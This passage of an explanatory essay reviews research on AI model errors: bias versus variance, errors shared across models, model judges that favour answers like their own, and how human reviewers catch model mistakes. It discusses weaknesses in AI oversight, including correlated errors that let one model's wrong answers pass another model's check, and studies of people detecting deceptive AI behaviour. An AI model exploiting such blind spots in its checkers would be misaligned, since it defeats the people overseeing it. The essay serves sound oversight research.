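where bias² is the squared distance from the right answer to the average of the runs. If the model answers A four times in ten and B six times, its average is (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0). Then bias² is 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72. The average error is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, which leaves 0.48 for variance.

| Answers in ten runs | Average error | Bias² | Variance | Variance as a share of error | Most common answer |
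|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B ten times | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0% | Wrong |
| A four times, B six times | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% | Wrong |
| A four times, B, C and D twice each | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% | Right |
| A nine times, B once | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% | Right |

The two middle rows have the same accuracy, but a majority vote over the ten runs gives the right answer only when the wrong answers are scattered.

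Whether errors repeat matters even more for a model that is nearly always right. Suppose one model always misses the same 10 questions out of 1,000, and another has an independent 1% chance of error each time it answers a question. Both are 99% accurate. If users ask each question three times and take the majority answer, the first model still gets 10 wrong, while the second gets about 0.3 wrong on average.

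### Incoherent errors on long problems

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this split in *The Hot Mess of AI* to ask whether very capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically and pursuing no goal. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if every error is consistent and 1 if every error is inconsistent. Their main results use a version with logarithms of probabilities, but the squared version above gave similar results.

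The researchers ran each model, unchanged, at least 30 times on each question. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), 500 software repairs from SWE-bench and questions about AI safety. The commercial models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which newer models have since replaced.

On all these tasks, incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Among answers to the same question, those with longer reasoning than the median were still clearly more incoherent than those with shorter reasoning, so the rise isn't explained only by harder questions taking more reasoning. Accuracy differed little between the two groups. Unusually long reasoning is therefore little evidence that an answer is wrong, but it is a good reason to expect that a wrong answer would change if the user asked again.

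In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors at every difficulty level. As models grew, their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Questions counted as easy if the largest Qwen3 model reasoned only briefly about them. Reasoning length is a rough proxy for how hard people find a question, since models wrote more on Korean exam questions that more students missed.

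Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so the networks' ability to aim for the minimum improved faster than their ability to reach it reliably.

Averaging several of o4-mini's answers to the science questions reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged, as the theory predicts. Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging is often impractical for agents, whose actions can't always be undone and tried again. Giving models a larger reasoning budget reduced incoherence only slightly.

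Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures on complex tasks will probably resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. For someone checking a model's work, the trend on hard questions is encouraging because inconsistent errors can be exposed. The trend on easy questions is less encouraging because larger models repeated their errors more, and a reviewer is least likely to look for errors there. Mistakes in the answer key could also produce the trend on easy questions. The researchers assumed there were none, but a good model will give the true answer to a mislabelled question every time, and this will register as pure bias.

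### Consistent and wrong

More recent models repeat many of their errors. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 finance questions, mostly from professional examinations. They altered each question in up to ten ways, such as reordering the options, paraphrasing or translating, and made three variants of each kind. They measured how closely each model's answers to the original and its variants agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1.

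An answer counted as consistent if this score was at least 0.8. With four answers to a multiple-choice question, one answer that differs from the rest lowers the score to about 0.59, so all four must be the same to reach 0.8.

| | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Inconsistent answers were almost six times as likely to be wrong as consistent ones, but nearly 90% of all answers were consistent, so consistent answers still accounted for 60% of the errors. A reviewer who rechecked only the inconsistent answers would read about a tenth of the answers and find 40% of the errors. Each question appears in many altered forms, so many of these errors are repeated errors on the same question.

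The researchers also found that 77.7% of the consistent errors were the same wrong answer in every variant. That figure may be too low, because they recorded no identical answers for questions with irrelevant text added, even though these answers had high consistency scores.

These results don't fully match the pattern in *The Hot Mess of AI*. On the second-level exam for financial analysts, 58% of errors were consistent, compared with 48% on the easier first level. Difficulty may affect consistency differently on exam questions than on tasks that need long reasoning.

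Agents show a similar mixture. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times each on 200 questions that required searching through documents. Taking the majority of three runs raised accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. For three of the models, answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy to 87% to 88%, 6 to 14 points above a single run, but left about two fifths of the questions unanswered. Repeated runs were therefore more useful for deciding which answers to trust than for finding the right answer.

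By Mehta's measure, 61% of the errors made by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most accurate model, were consistent, compared with 25% for Llama 3.1 70B. One would expect this if improving a model removes occasional errors before consistent ones, but a comparison of two models can't establish that.

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (July 2026), Ding analysed 265,000 answers that 53 members of a graduate computer science class had collected by asking older OpenAI models each question 50 times. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of runs on 77% of the graduate-level science questions, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but about as accurate.

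Some of this consistency was unrelated to the content of the answers. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and it chose the same answer, judged by content, on only 35% of them. Both models also tended to avoid option D regardless of how the options were ordered. Changing the order exposed these errors, which repeating the questions word for word would not have done. The consistent errors that Zhang and colleagues found often persisted after this kind of change, so they are harder to expose.

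### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Asking a second model from a different company may not catch an error that the first model repeats. Zhang and colleagues found 159 items that both of their models consistently got wrong, compared with about 45 that they expected if the models failed independently. But the 45 seems to be the expected number of shared errors of any kind, and there were 282 of those. If each model was consistently wrong on about 5% of items, independent models would have shared only about 12 consistent errors, so the real excess is probably larger than the study reports.

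*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied the answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on the other. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. More accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no announced connection between the two models.

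Error consistency (κ) ignores which wrong answer each model gives. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore changed it. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), has the same form as κ:

CAPA = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp).

But *c*_obs is now the share of questions on which the two models give the same answer. For questions with *n* options, the agreement expected by chance is

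*c*_exp = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) / (*n* − 1),

because two models that are both wrong have *n* − 1 wrong options to choose from. If the models give a probability for each option, CAPA uses the probability that answers drawn from the two models would match.

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly, and there are 12 questions that both get wrong. κ is 0.5 whichever wrong options they choose. Chance agreement for CAPA is 0.64 + 0.04 / 3, or about 0.65. If the models choose the same wrong option on 9 of the 12 questions, they give the same answer on 81 questions overall, and CAPA is 0.45. If they match on only 4 of the 12, as expected if they chose wrong options at random, CAPA is 0.31. That is still well above zero because the models miss many of the same questions, so a high CAPA can reflect either shared difficulty or shared misconceptions.

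Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. CAPA, their measure of how similar two models' mistakes are, rose with accuracy on both of their benchmarks and in all 14 subjects of one of them. Part of the rise may come from the weakest models, which often have to guess, because guesses match no more often than chance. The comparison covers models from 2025 and earlier, so it doesn't show whether the trend has continued in later models.

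### One model judging another

Companies often use one model to grade another's answers. If the grader would have made the same mistake, it will probably approve the wrong answer.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers from up to 39 others without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, but only 67% of those from the more accurate Llama-3.1-70B. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65.

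Kim and colleagues used each judge model's own answers as the answer key. This overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge and underestimated the accuracy of stronger ones. The overestimate arose because a wrong answer counted as correct when the judge had given the same one. As models improve, developers have more reason to let them check each other, but the results will be less trustworthy if the models' errors also become more alike.

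A judge from a different company may not help much. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, by Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), explains why. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The left-hand term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the right-hand term is the extra overlap from correlation.

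| Each model's error rate | Correlation of errors | False claims both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |

Making the models more different reduces shared errors a little, but halving their error rates cuts shared errors by more than half. The two correlations in the table are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured for pairs from the same model family and pairs from different families, using one method of reading the models' internal activity. Accepted false claims fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with that method but rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. For someone choosing a second model as a checker, its accuracy therefore matters more than who made it.

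Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove that some shared errors exist without knowing the right answers. They showed models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as the claims that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that each accept both share an error. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and both also accept the true claim in 6 of those 10. The method detects those 6 shared errors but misses the other 4, where at least one model rejects the true claim. Without the right answers, that model's response looks the same as a confident correct answer.

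After the researchers corrected for models' tendency to say yes, this check revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the test collection. The check works only for claims with a clear opposite.

### Hard questions or shared training

Two unrelated models will share more errors simply because some questions are harder than others. Suppose each model has a 1% chance of failing each of 900 easy questions and a 50% chance of failing each of 100 hard ones. Each model will make about 59 errors. If the models fail independently on each question, they will share about 25 errors, seven times the 3.5 they would share if all the questions were equally hard.

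The comparison by Zhang and colleagues treats all questions as equally hard, so the excess they found doesn't show that the models learned the same misconceptions. Comparing which wrong options the models chose partly avoids this problem. Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 GPQA questions they both missed (71%), compared with 38% expected from how often each model chose each letter. But exam writers often include wrong options that people are likely to choose, and models may choose them for the same reason. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others and that they did not control for difficulty.

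Goel and colleagues found similar overlap at nearly every level of difficulty, with a slight rise on the hardest questions, and concluded that difficulty did not explain the trend. However, they called a question hard if few models answered it correctly, so their test cannot show whether people would find it hard too. For example, a question would count as hard if all the models had learned the same misconception about it from the web.

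Comparing different models on the same questions gives better evidence that shared training makes their errors alike. On the larger leaderboard, two models agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, and about 8 points more often if they had the same architecture. The difference between model families in the study by Gorbett and colleagues is similar evidence, although it was no longer statistically clear when they compared only models of similar size. Goel and colleagues found that CAPA between Falcon3 and Llama 3.1 rose from 0.04 to 0.17 after the models were trained to follow instructions. Such training also makes models overconfident, which can raise CAPA by itself, so the rise may overstate how much more alike their errors became.

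These comparisons show that shared training contributes, but they underestimate how much, because nearly all language models learn from similar web text and comparing them with each other can't reveal the effect of something they all share. To detect that effect, researchers need people's answers to the same questions. Shared errors on questions that people also miss are human-hard, but if people get the questions right, the models probably share a weakness that comes from how they learn.

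There is good evidence that language models share errors, but much less about whether people would share them. Goel, Kim, Zhang, Ding, Gorbett and their colleagues did not compare the models' shared errors with people's errors. Researchers did make this comparison for older image networks. On some altered pictures, the networks agreed with each other far more than with people, so human difficulty could not explain most of their agreement. On student exams, the order of question difficulty for 21 language models was also only weakly related to the order for students, but mainly because the models solved many questions that students found hard.

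### What faulty answer keys add

Mistakes in an answer key inflate the measured overlap between models' errors, because good models all give the true answer and researchers mark them all wrong. The effect grows as models improve. If the key is wrong on 10 of 1,000 questions and two models answer those 10 correctly, researchers will count 10 shared errors even if the models' real errors are independent.

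| Recorded errors per model | Shared errors expected by chance | Shared errors recorded | κ between the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40 | 47 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 12 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 10 | 0.49 |

The models appear to make more and more similar errors, although their real errors are unrelated throughout.

Faulty answer keys probably explain little of the trend that Goel and colleagues found, because even their better models missed a large share of the questions. Faulty keys could explain more in the finance study, but they would have to affect about 6% of the items to account for all 282 shared errors. That rate would be high for professional examinations, though perhaps not for the free-form calculations, where 83% of the errors were consistent.

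The few direct checks found false errors. Mehta reports that about 30% of the consistent errors on the hardest questions were not real. For example, the grading program rejected "Pasek and Paul" because the key had "Pasek & Paul". One person made these judgments. Ding noticed that some science questions seemed ambiguous or mislabelled. On one of them, the key gave B and all four models answered D.

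However, Gorbett and colleagues also found correlated errors on a collection of simple statements with almost no labelling mistakes. Some of these statements compare two numbers and would be easy for nearly anyone, but the published averages don't show how many of the shared errors were on these comparisons.

Questions that every model gets wrong are an obvious place to look for faulty answer keys. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 such questions among about 12,000, and on some of them all 37 models chose the same wrong answer. Experts could recheck the 160 questions in a few days, and people could answer them without seeing the key. This would separate the mislabelled questions from those that people also find hard and those that only models get wrong.

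## Whether people can predict and catch the errors

Most users have no panel of experts to recheck a model's answers. They have to guess which answers are wrong, read them and recognise the mistakes, and they can fail at any step.

### Guessing what a model can do

If a model answers an economics question correctly, few people will doubt that it can do simple arithmetic. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call such inferences the human generalization function. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them a model's answer to a different question, and asked again. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer didn't change people's estimates, so the researchers looked for pairs where it did. They collected 18,972 responses across 79 kinds of task.

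A better model can be less useful if people generalise wrongly from what they have seen it do. In an example from the paper, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who has seen it solve multivariable problems may give it all her calculus, and she will then get more wrong answers than from the first model, which she trusts only with arithmetic.

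To check real models, the researchers trained BERT, a small older language model, to predict how people's beliefs change. They used it to estimate people's confidence in eight models' answers and scored each answer as

*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*).

Here *y* is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, *b* is people's estimated confidence, and α is how much a wrong answer matters compared with a right one. An α of 1 suits a user who relies on a model whenever she is at least 50% confident in it, and an α of 99 suits one who requires 99% confidence. At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 scored best of the eight models (0.569) and Alpaca, a small open model, scored worst (0.466). At 99%, Alpaca scored best (0.392) and GPT-4 scored worst (0.379).

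Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse where mistakes do serious harm, but their results suggest only that people doubt a strong model's wrong answers no more than a weak one's. With α at 99, the score depends almost entirely on the wrong answers, and it implies that people would give GPT-4's wrong answers about a 62% chance of being right and Alpaca's about 61%. A gap this small could be chance in a sample of 500 pairs of questions, although the three Llama-2 models also scored worse as they got larger. The researchers also scaled the scores without accounting for how many wrong answers each model gives. If GPT-4 is wrong half as often as Alpaca, it will mislead its users about half as often, despite its slightly worse score.

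No published study seems to have repeated this measurement on newer models. The nearest is *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), which includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The study varied the model people used separately from the description they saw, so someone could be using the weakest model while reading that it was the strongest. Users' evaluations reflected their expectations more than the model's performance. This doesn't show which questions people expect a model to get wrong.

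Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people expect AI to struggle with the problems humans find hard, though they used an old model, ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT answered 82% of 414 school mathematics problems correctly, and its errors were unrelated to how many people missed each problem. Participants still expected it to do worse on problems that more people missed. For each additional percentage point of people who missed a problem, participants lowered their estimate of ChatGPT's chance of solving it by about 0.32 points, compared with 0.65 points when they were predicting another person.

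In a second experiment, people chose 60 times between a human and the AI, and learned after each choice whether it had succeeded. The AI was right on 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while humans were right on 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. The best policy was therefore to give the AI only the hard problems. But 34% of participants ended up giving it every problem when it had a name and a chatty manner, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a black box. Those participants apparently assumed that a system better than people at hard problems must also be better at easy ones. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly found that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

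But people trust a model less after they see it make a bizarre mistake. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents useless answers from a parenting chatbot whose answers were mostly very useful. Afterwards, 49% of parents chose to receive a link to the chatbot when the answers were on topic, compared with 39% when they were unreasonable by human standards, such as advice on baby food in reply to a question about car seats. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites similar evidence that people underestimate detectors that fail on easy-looking images. A user may therefore trust a model too much until she happens to see it fail on a case humans find easy, and too little afterwards.

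People can sometimes predict the errors. In the experiment on ordinary photographs, they could usually tell which pictures image networks would find hard, at least in extreme cases.

### When two judges are better than one

A person and a model that make different mistakes could in principle correct each other. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured how much this helps. They collected 28,997 human answers to distorted pictures and ran five image networks on the same pictures. They then used a statistical model to combine the answers and confidence of any two judges, whether people or networks, into one answer.

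For two equally able judges, their formula for the strength of the merged evidence reduces to

*r* = *s* × √(2 / (1 + ρ)),

where *s* is how strongly each judge's own evidence separates the right label from a wrong one, and ρ is the correlation between the two judges' evidence. The lower the correlation, the more the second judge adds. The correlation was about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks, but only about 0.4 between a person and a network. If there are two possible answers and each judge alone is right 80% of the time, merging their evidence gives about 82% accuracy at a correlation of 0.7, 84% at 0.4 and 88% at zero.

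A person paired with a network outperformed both pairs of people and pairs of networks only when the person and the network were about equally accurate. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) shows theoretically that the more accurate both partners are, the less correlated their errors must be for the team to beat its members. This is discouraging for teams with strong models, because the errors of nearly perfect partners must be almost uncorrelated.

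These results concern a formula that merges two answers. In practice, a person usually sees the model's answer and then decides, which works less well. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

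When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). In one set of experiments, people identified 81% of birds correctly, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule the AI.

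Their update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 420 papers on generative AI and finds the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of the two partners working alone (−0.35). AI agents did most of the reviewing, and only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. Choosing the better partner after seeing the results also slightly overstates how good that partner is, because luck helps decide which one scores higher. That bias is probably too small to explain the loss when the AI is much stronger than the person, as it usually is when someone checks an accurate model.

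### Reviewers who see a convincing wrong answer

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a field experiment with consultants, shows how a good reviewer can be misled. The researchers designed a business problem that GPT-4 would get wrong without guidance. A spreadsheet seemed to contain everything needed to pick a company's most promising brand, but details in some interviews changed the conclusion. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants recommended the right brand. With GPT-4, 70.6% did, and with GPT-4 plus a short course on how to prompt it, 60% did.

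The AI also made wrong recommendations more coherent. Graders who didn't know the right answer scored the recommendations for coherence out of ten, and wrong ones written with AI scored about 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than wrong ones written without it. A manager who relies on muddled writing to spot muddled thinking would have lost that clue.

The researchers chose this single task because the model failed at it. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, recalls in One Useful Thing's *centaurs and cyborgs* that even in 2023 it was hard to find a task on which skilled people would consistently beat the AI. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when a model is wrong, but does not measure how often it is wrong.

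More recent experiments use stronger models and many tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared lay people with GPT-5-mini on questions about facts, long documents, reasoning and deception. The model was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer of several people was right 49.9% of the time. The majority was right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. These figures imply that the majority was right on about 29% of the questions the model missed and about 60% of those it got right, so the model's errors fell mostly on questions that were hard for these people too. The best way of combining the two was 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the model alone.

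*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found more room for correction. Its 416 participants made 35,613 judgments on tasks such as spotting unsafe plans or deceptive behaviour by an AI. Groups of three people working without AI help correctly answered 36.7% of the questions that a Claude Sonnet model missed. The errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini were also more correlated with each other than with people's errors, so a person offers a more independent check than a second model does.

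Help from the model removed much of that independence. When people saw Sonnet's three most likely answers, in random order and with short reasons, they got only 20.6% of its missed questions right. Their accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the questions Sonnet had answered correctly, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. Help also lowered people's accuracy at recognising detailed plans as unsafe, from 89.7% to 81.2%.

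The researchers didn't design the comparison to prove that assistance caused the drop. They also excluded tests on which models scored 70% or more, so the results come from a model that was wrong about a third of the time. Neither experiment shows how well people catch errors from a model that is right 97% of the time on ordinary work.

How a model presents its help may affect whether people rely on it too much. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked facts with an AI assistant. They relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, confidence and explanation, and more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence.

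### What a reviewer would catch

Suppose models A and B each make 25 errors in 1,000 cases, of which people find 100 hard and 900 easy. Twenty of A's errors are on the hard cases, and 20 of B's are on the easy ones. If reviewers recognise 95% of the errors they read on easy cases and 40% of those on hard cases, checking only the hard cases catches 8 of A's errors and 2 of B's. Checking every case catches about 13 of A's and 21 of B's.

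Reviewing only the hard cases thus finds most of the errors that a full review would find in A's work, with a tenth of the reading. For B, it is no better than reviewing 100 cases chosen at random, which would catch 2.1 errors on average. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

| Errors caught | A, hard cases only | A, all cases | B, hard cases only | B, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
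| Starting assumptions | 8 | 12.8 | 2 | 21 |
| Expert reviewers recognise 80% of hard errors | 16 | 20.8 | 4 | 23 |
| Reviewers pick 70 hard cases and 30 easy ones by mistake | 5.8 | 12.8 | 2.0 | 21 |
| In a full review, attention fades and recognition falls to 60% and 25% | 8 | 8 | 2 | 13.3 |
| Reviewers also spoil 1% of the correct answers they read (net gain) | 7.2 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 11.3 |

If the reviewer's attention fades, a full review has no advantage for A, because a tired reviewer of 1,000 cases catches no more errors than a fresh reviewer of 100. In the last row, a full review is less useful for A than reading only the hard cases, because the reviewer spoils 1% of the 975 correct answers, which adds almost ten new errors. For B, a full review is the better choice in every row.

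These comparisons count cases, but reviewers run out of time. If an easy case takes ten seconds, like a photograph of mugs, and a hard one takes ten minutes, then the 900 easy cases take two and a half hours and the 100 hard ones nearly seventeen. A reviewer of B's work would catch 7.6 errors an hour on the easy cases and 0.12 on the hard ones. Even with A's work she would catch 1.9 an hour on the easy cases and 0.5 on the hard ones. So she should start with the easy cases for both models, as long as she can really check them that fast. In general, the cases to read first are those with the highest value of

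(error rate × chance of recognising an error) / time per case.

Recognising 95% of easy errors is also an optimistic assumption. Zhou and colleagues found that people accepted some wrong answers even on easy questions. If the reviewer reads the spreadsheet of mug counts without opening the photographs, she will recognise almost none of the miscounts, and she will catch about 2 errors instead of 21 in a full review of B's work.

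People probably pay less attention as models improve. Psychologists have found that people are more likely to miss what they're searching for when it is rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Mollick describes an experiment by his co-author Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and less skilled in their own judgment.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows how overtrust can reduce checking, though its reviewers were apparently AI models rather than people. Of the briefs they reviewed, 30% contained a wrong figure. When reviewers were told that the error rate was only 3%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs. When they knew the true rate, they looked something up in every review and no wrong figure got through. Across the whole experiment, reviewers corrected the wrong figure every time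 they looked up a line that exposed it, so their only difficulty was deciding to look.

### Choosing what to read

The next table compares ways to use a reviewer who has time to read 100 of the 1,000 answers, under the starting assumptions about what she recognises.

| How the reviewer chooses | A's errors caught | B's errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 hard cases | 8 | 2 |
| 100 cases at random | 1.3 | 2.1 |
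| The 100 answers with the lowest model confidence | 4.2 | 6.8 |
| The 100 hard cases, plus an automatic check that catches half of the easy errors | 10.5 | 12 |

A random audit catches few errors, but it can show whether an office's model is more like A or B. If the reviewer checks 100 randomly chosen easy cases every month, in a year she will find about 6 errors if the model is like A and about 25 if it is like B. She needs to work out each answer before looking at the model's, or she may repeat its mistakes.

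Audits also overstate the share of errors that fall on easy cases, because reviewers recognise errors on easy cases more often than on hard ones. Of A's errors that a full review finds, 37% would be on easy cases, although the true share is 20%. For B the figures are 90% and 80%. An office could correct for this by planting known errors and counting how many its reviewers find, which might also keep them alert. But *Counting the Bandages* warns that planted errors can be easier to spot than natural ones.

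The figures for model confidence are based on Shi and colleagues' measurements. When a right answer was paired at random with a wrong one, Sonnet had stated higher confidence in the right one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the confidence scores follow bell curves of equal width, about 8 of 25 errors would be among the 100 least confident answers. The table assumes that stated confidence is equally good at identifying easy and hard errors, and that it works as well at an overall accuracy of 97.5%. Nobody has tested these assumptions here.

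Other results are less encouraging. Gemini's figure was 68%, and in the study by Xu and colleagues GPT-5-mini's confidence carried no information on tasks about deception. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models were overconfident about which tasks they could do and stayed overconfident after repeated failures, although some, particularly Claude models, became substantially less so. When Shi and colleagues used confidence to choose between a person's answer and a model's, even the best rule for each setting did slightly worse on average than the better of the two alone. Jain and colleagues did gain accuracy this way in fact-checking, so the method may suit some tasks. It fails when the model is confidently wrong, because the answer never reaches the reviewer.

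Automatic checks suit errors on cases people find easy, because what is obvious to a person can often be written as a rule. A program can confirm that a column adds up, that a delivery date comes after the order date, or that a customer's name matches the one on file, and it works just as well when errors are rare. Such checks also make the remaining work easier for people. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reviews experiments in which people checked AI output more actively when checking took less effort or when the consequences of a mistake were more obvious.

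An automatic check may not catch half of the easy errors. That figure is an assumption, and the true share will vary from office to office. People can also only write rules for mistakes they have imagined. A random audit is most useful for finding the other mistakes, because an office that finds one miscounted photograph knows to recount the rest or have a separate program do it. The office needs to audit again when the developer releases a new version of the model, because the new version may fail on different cases.
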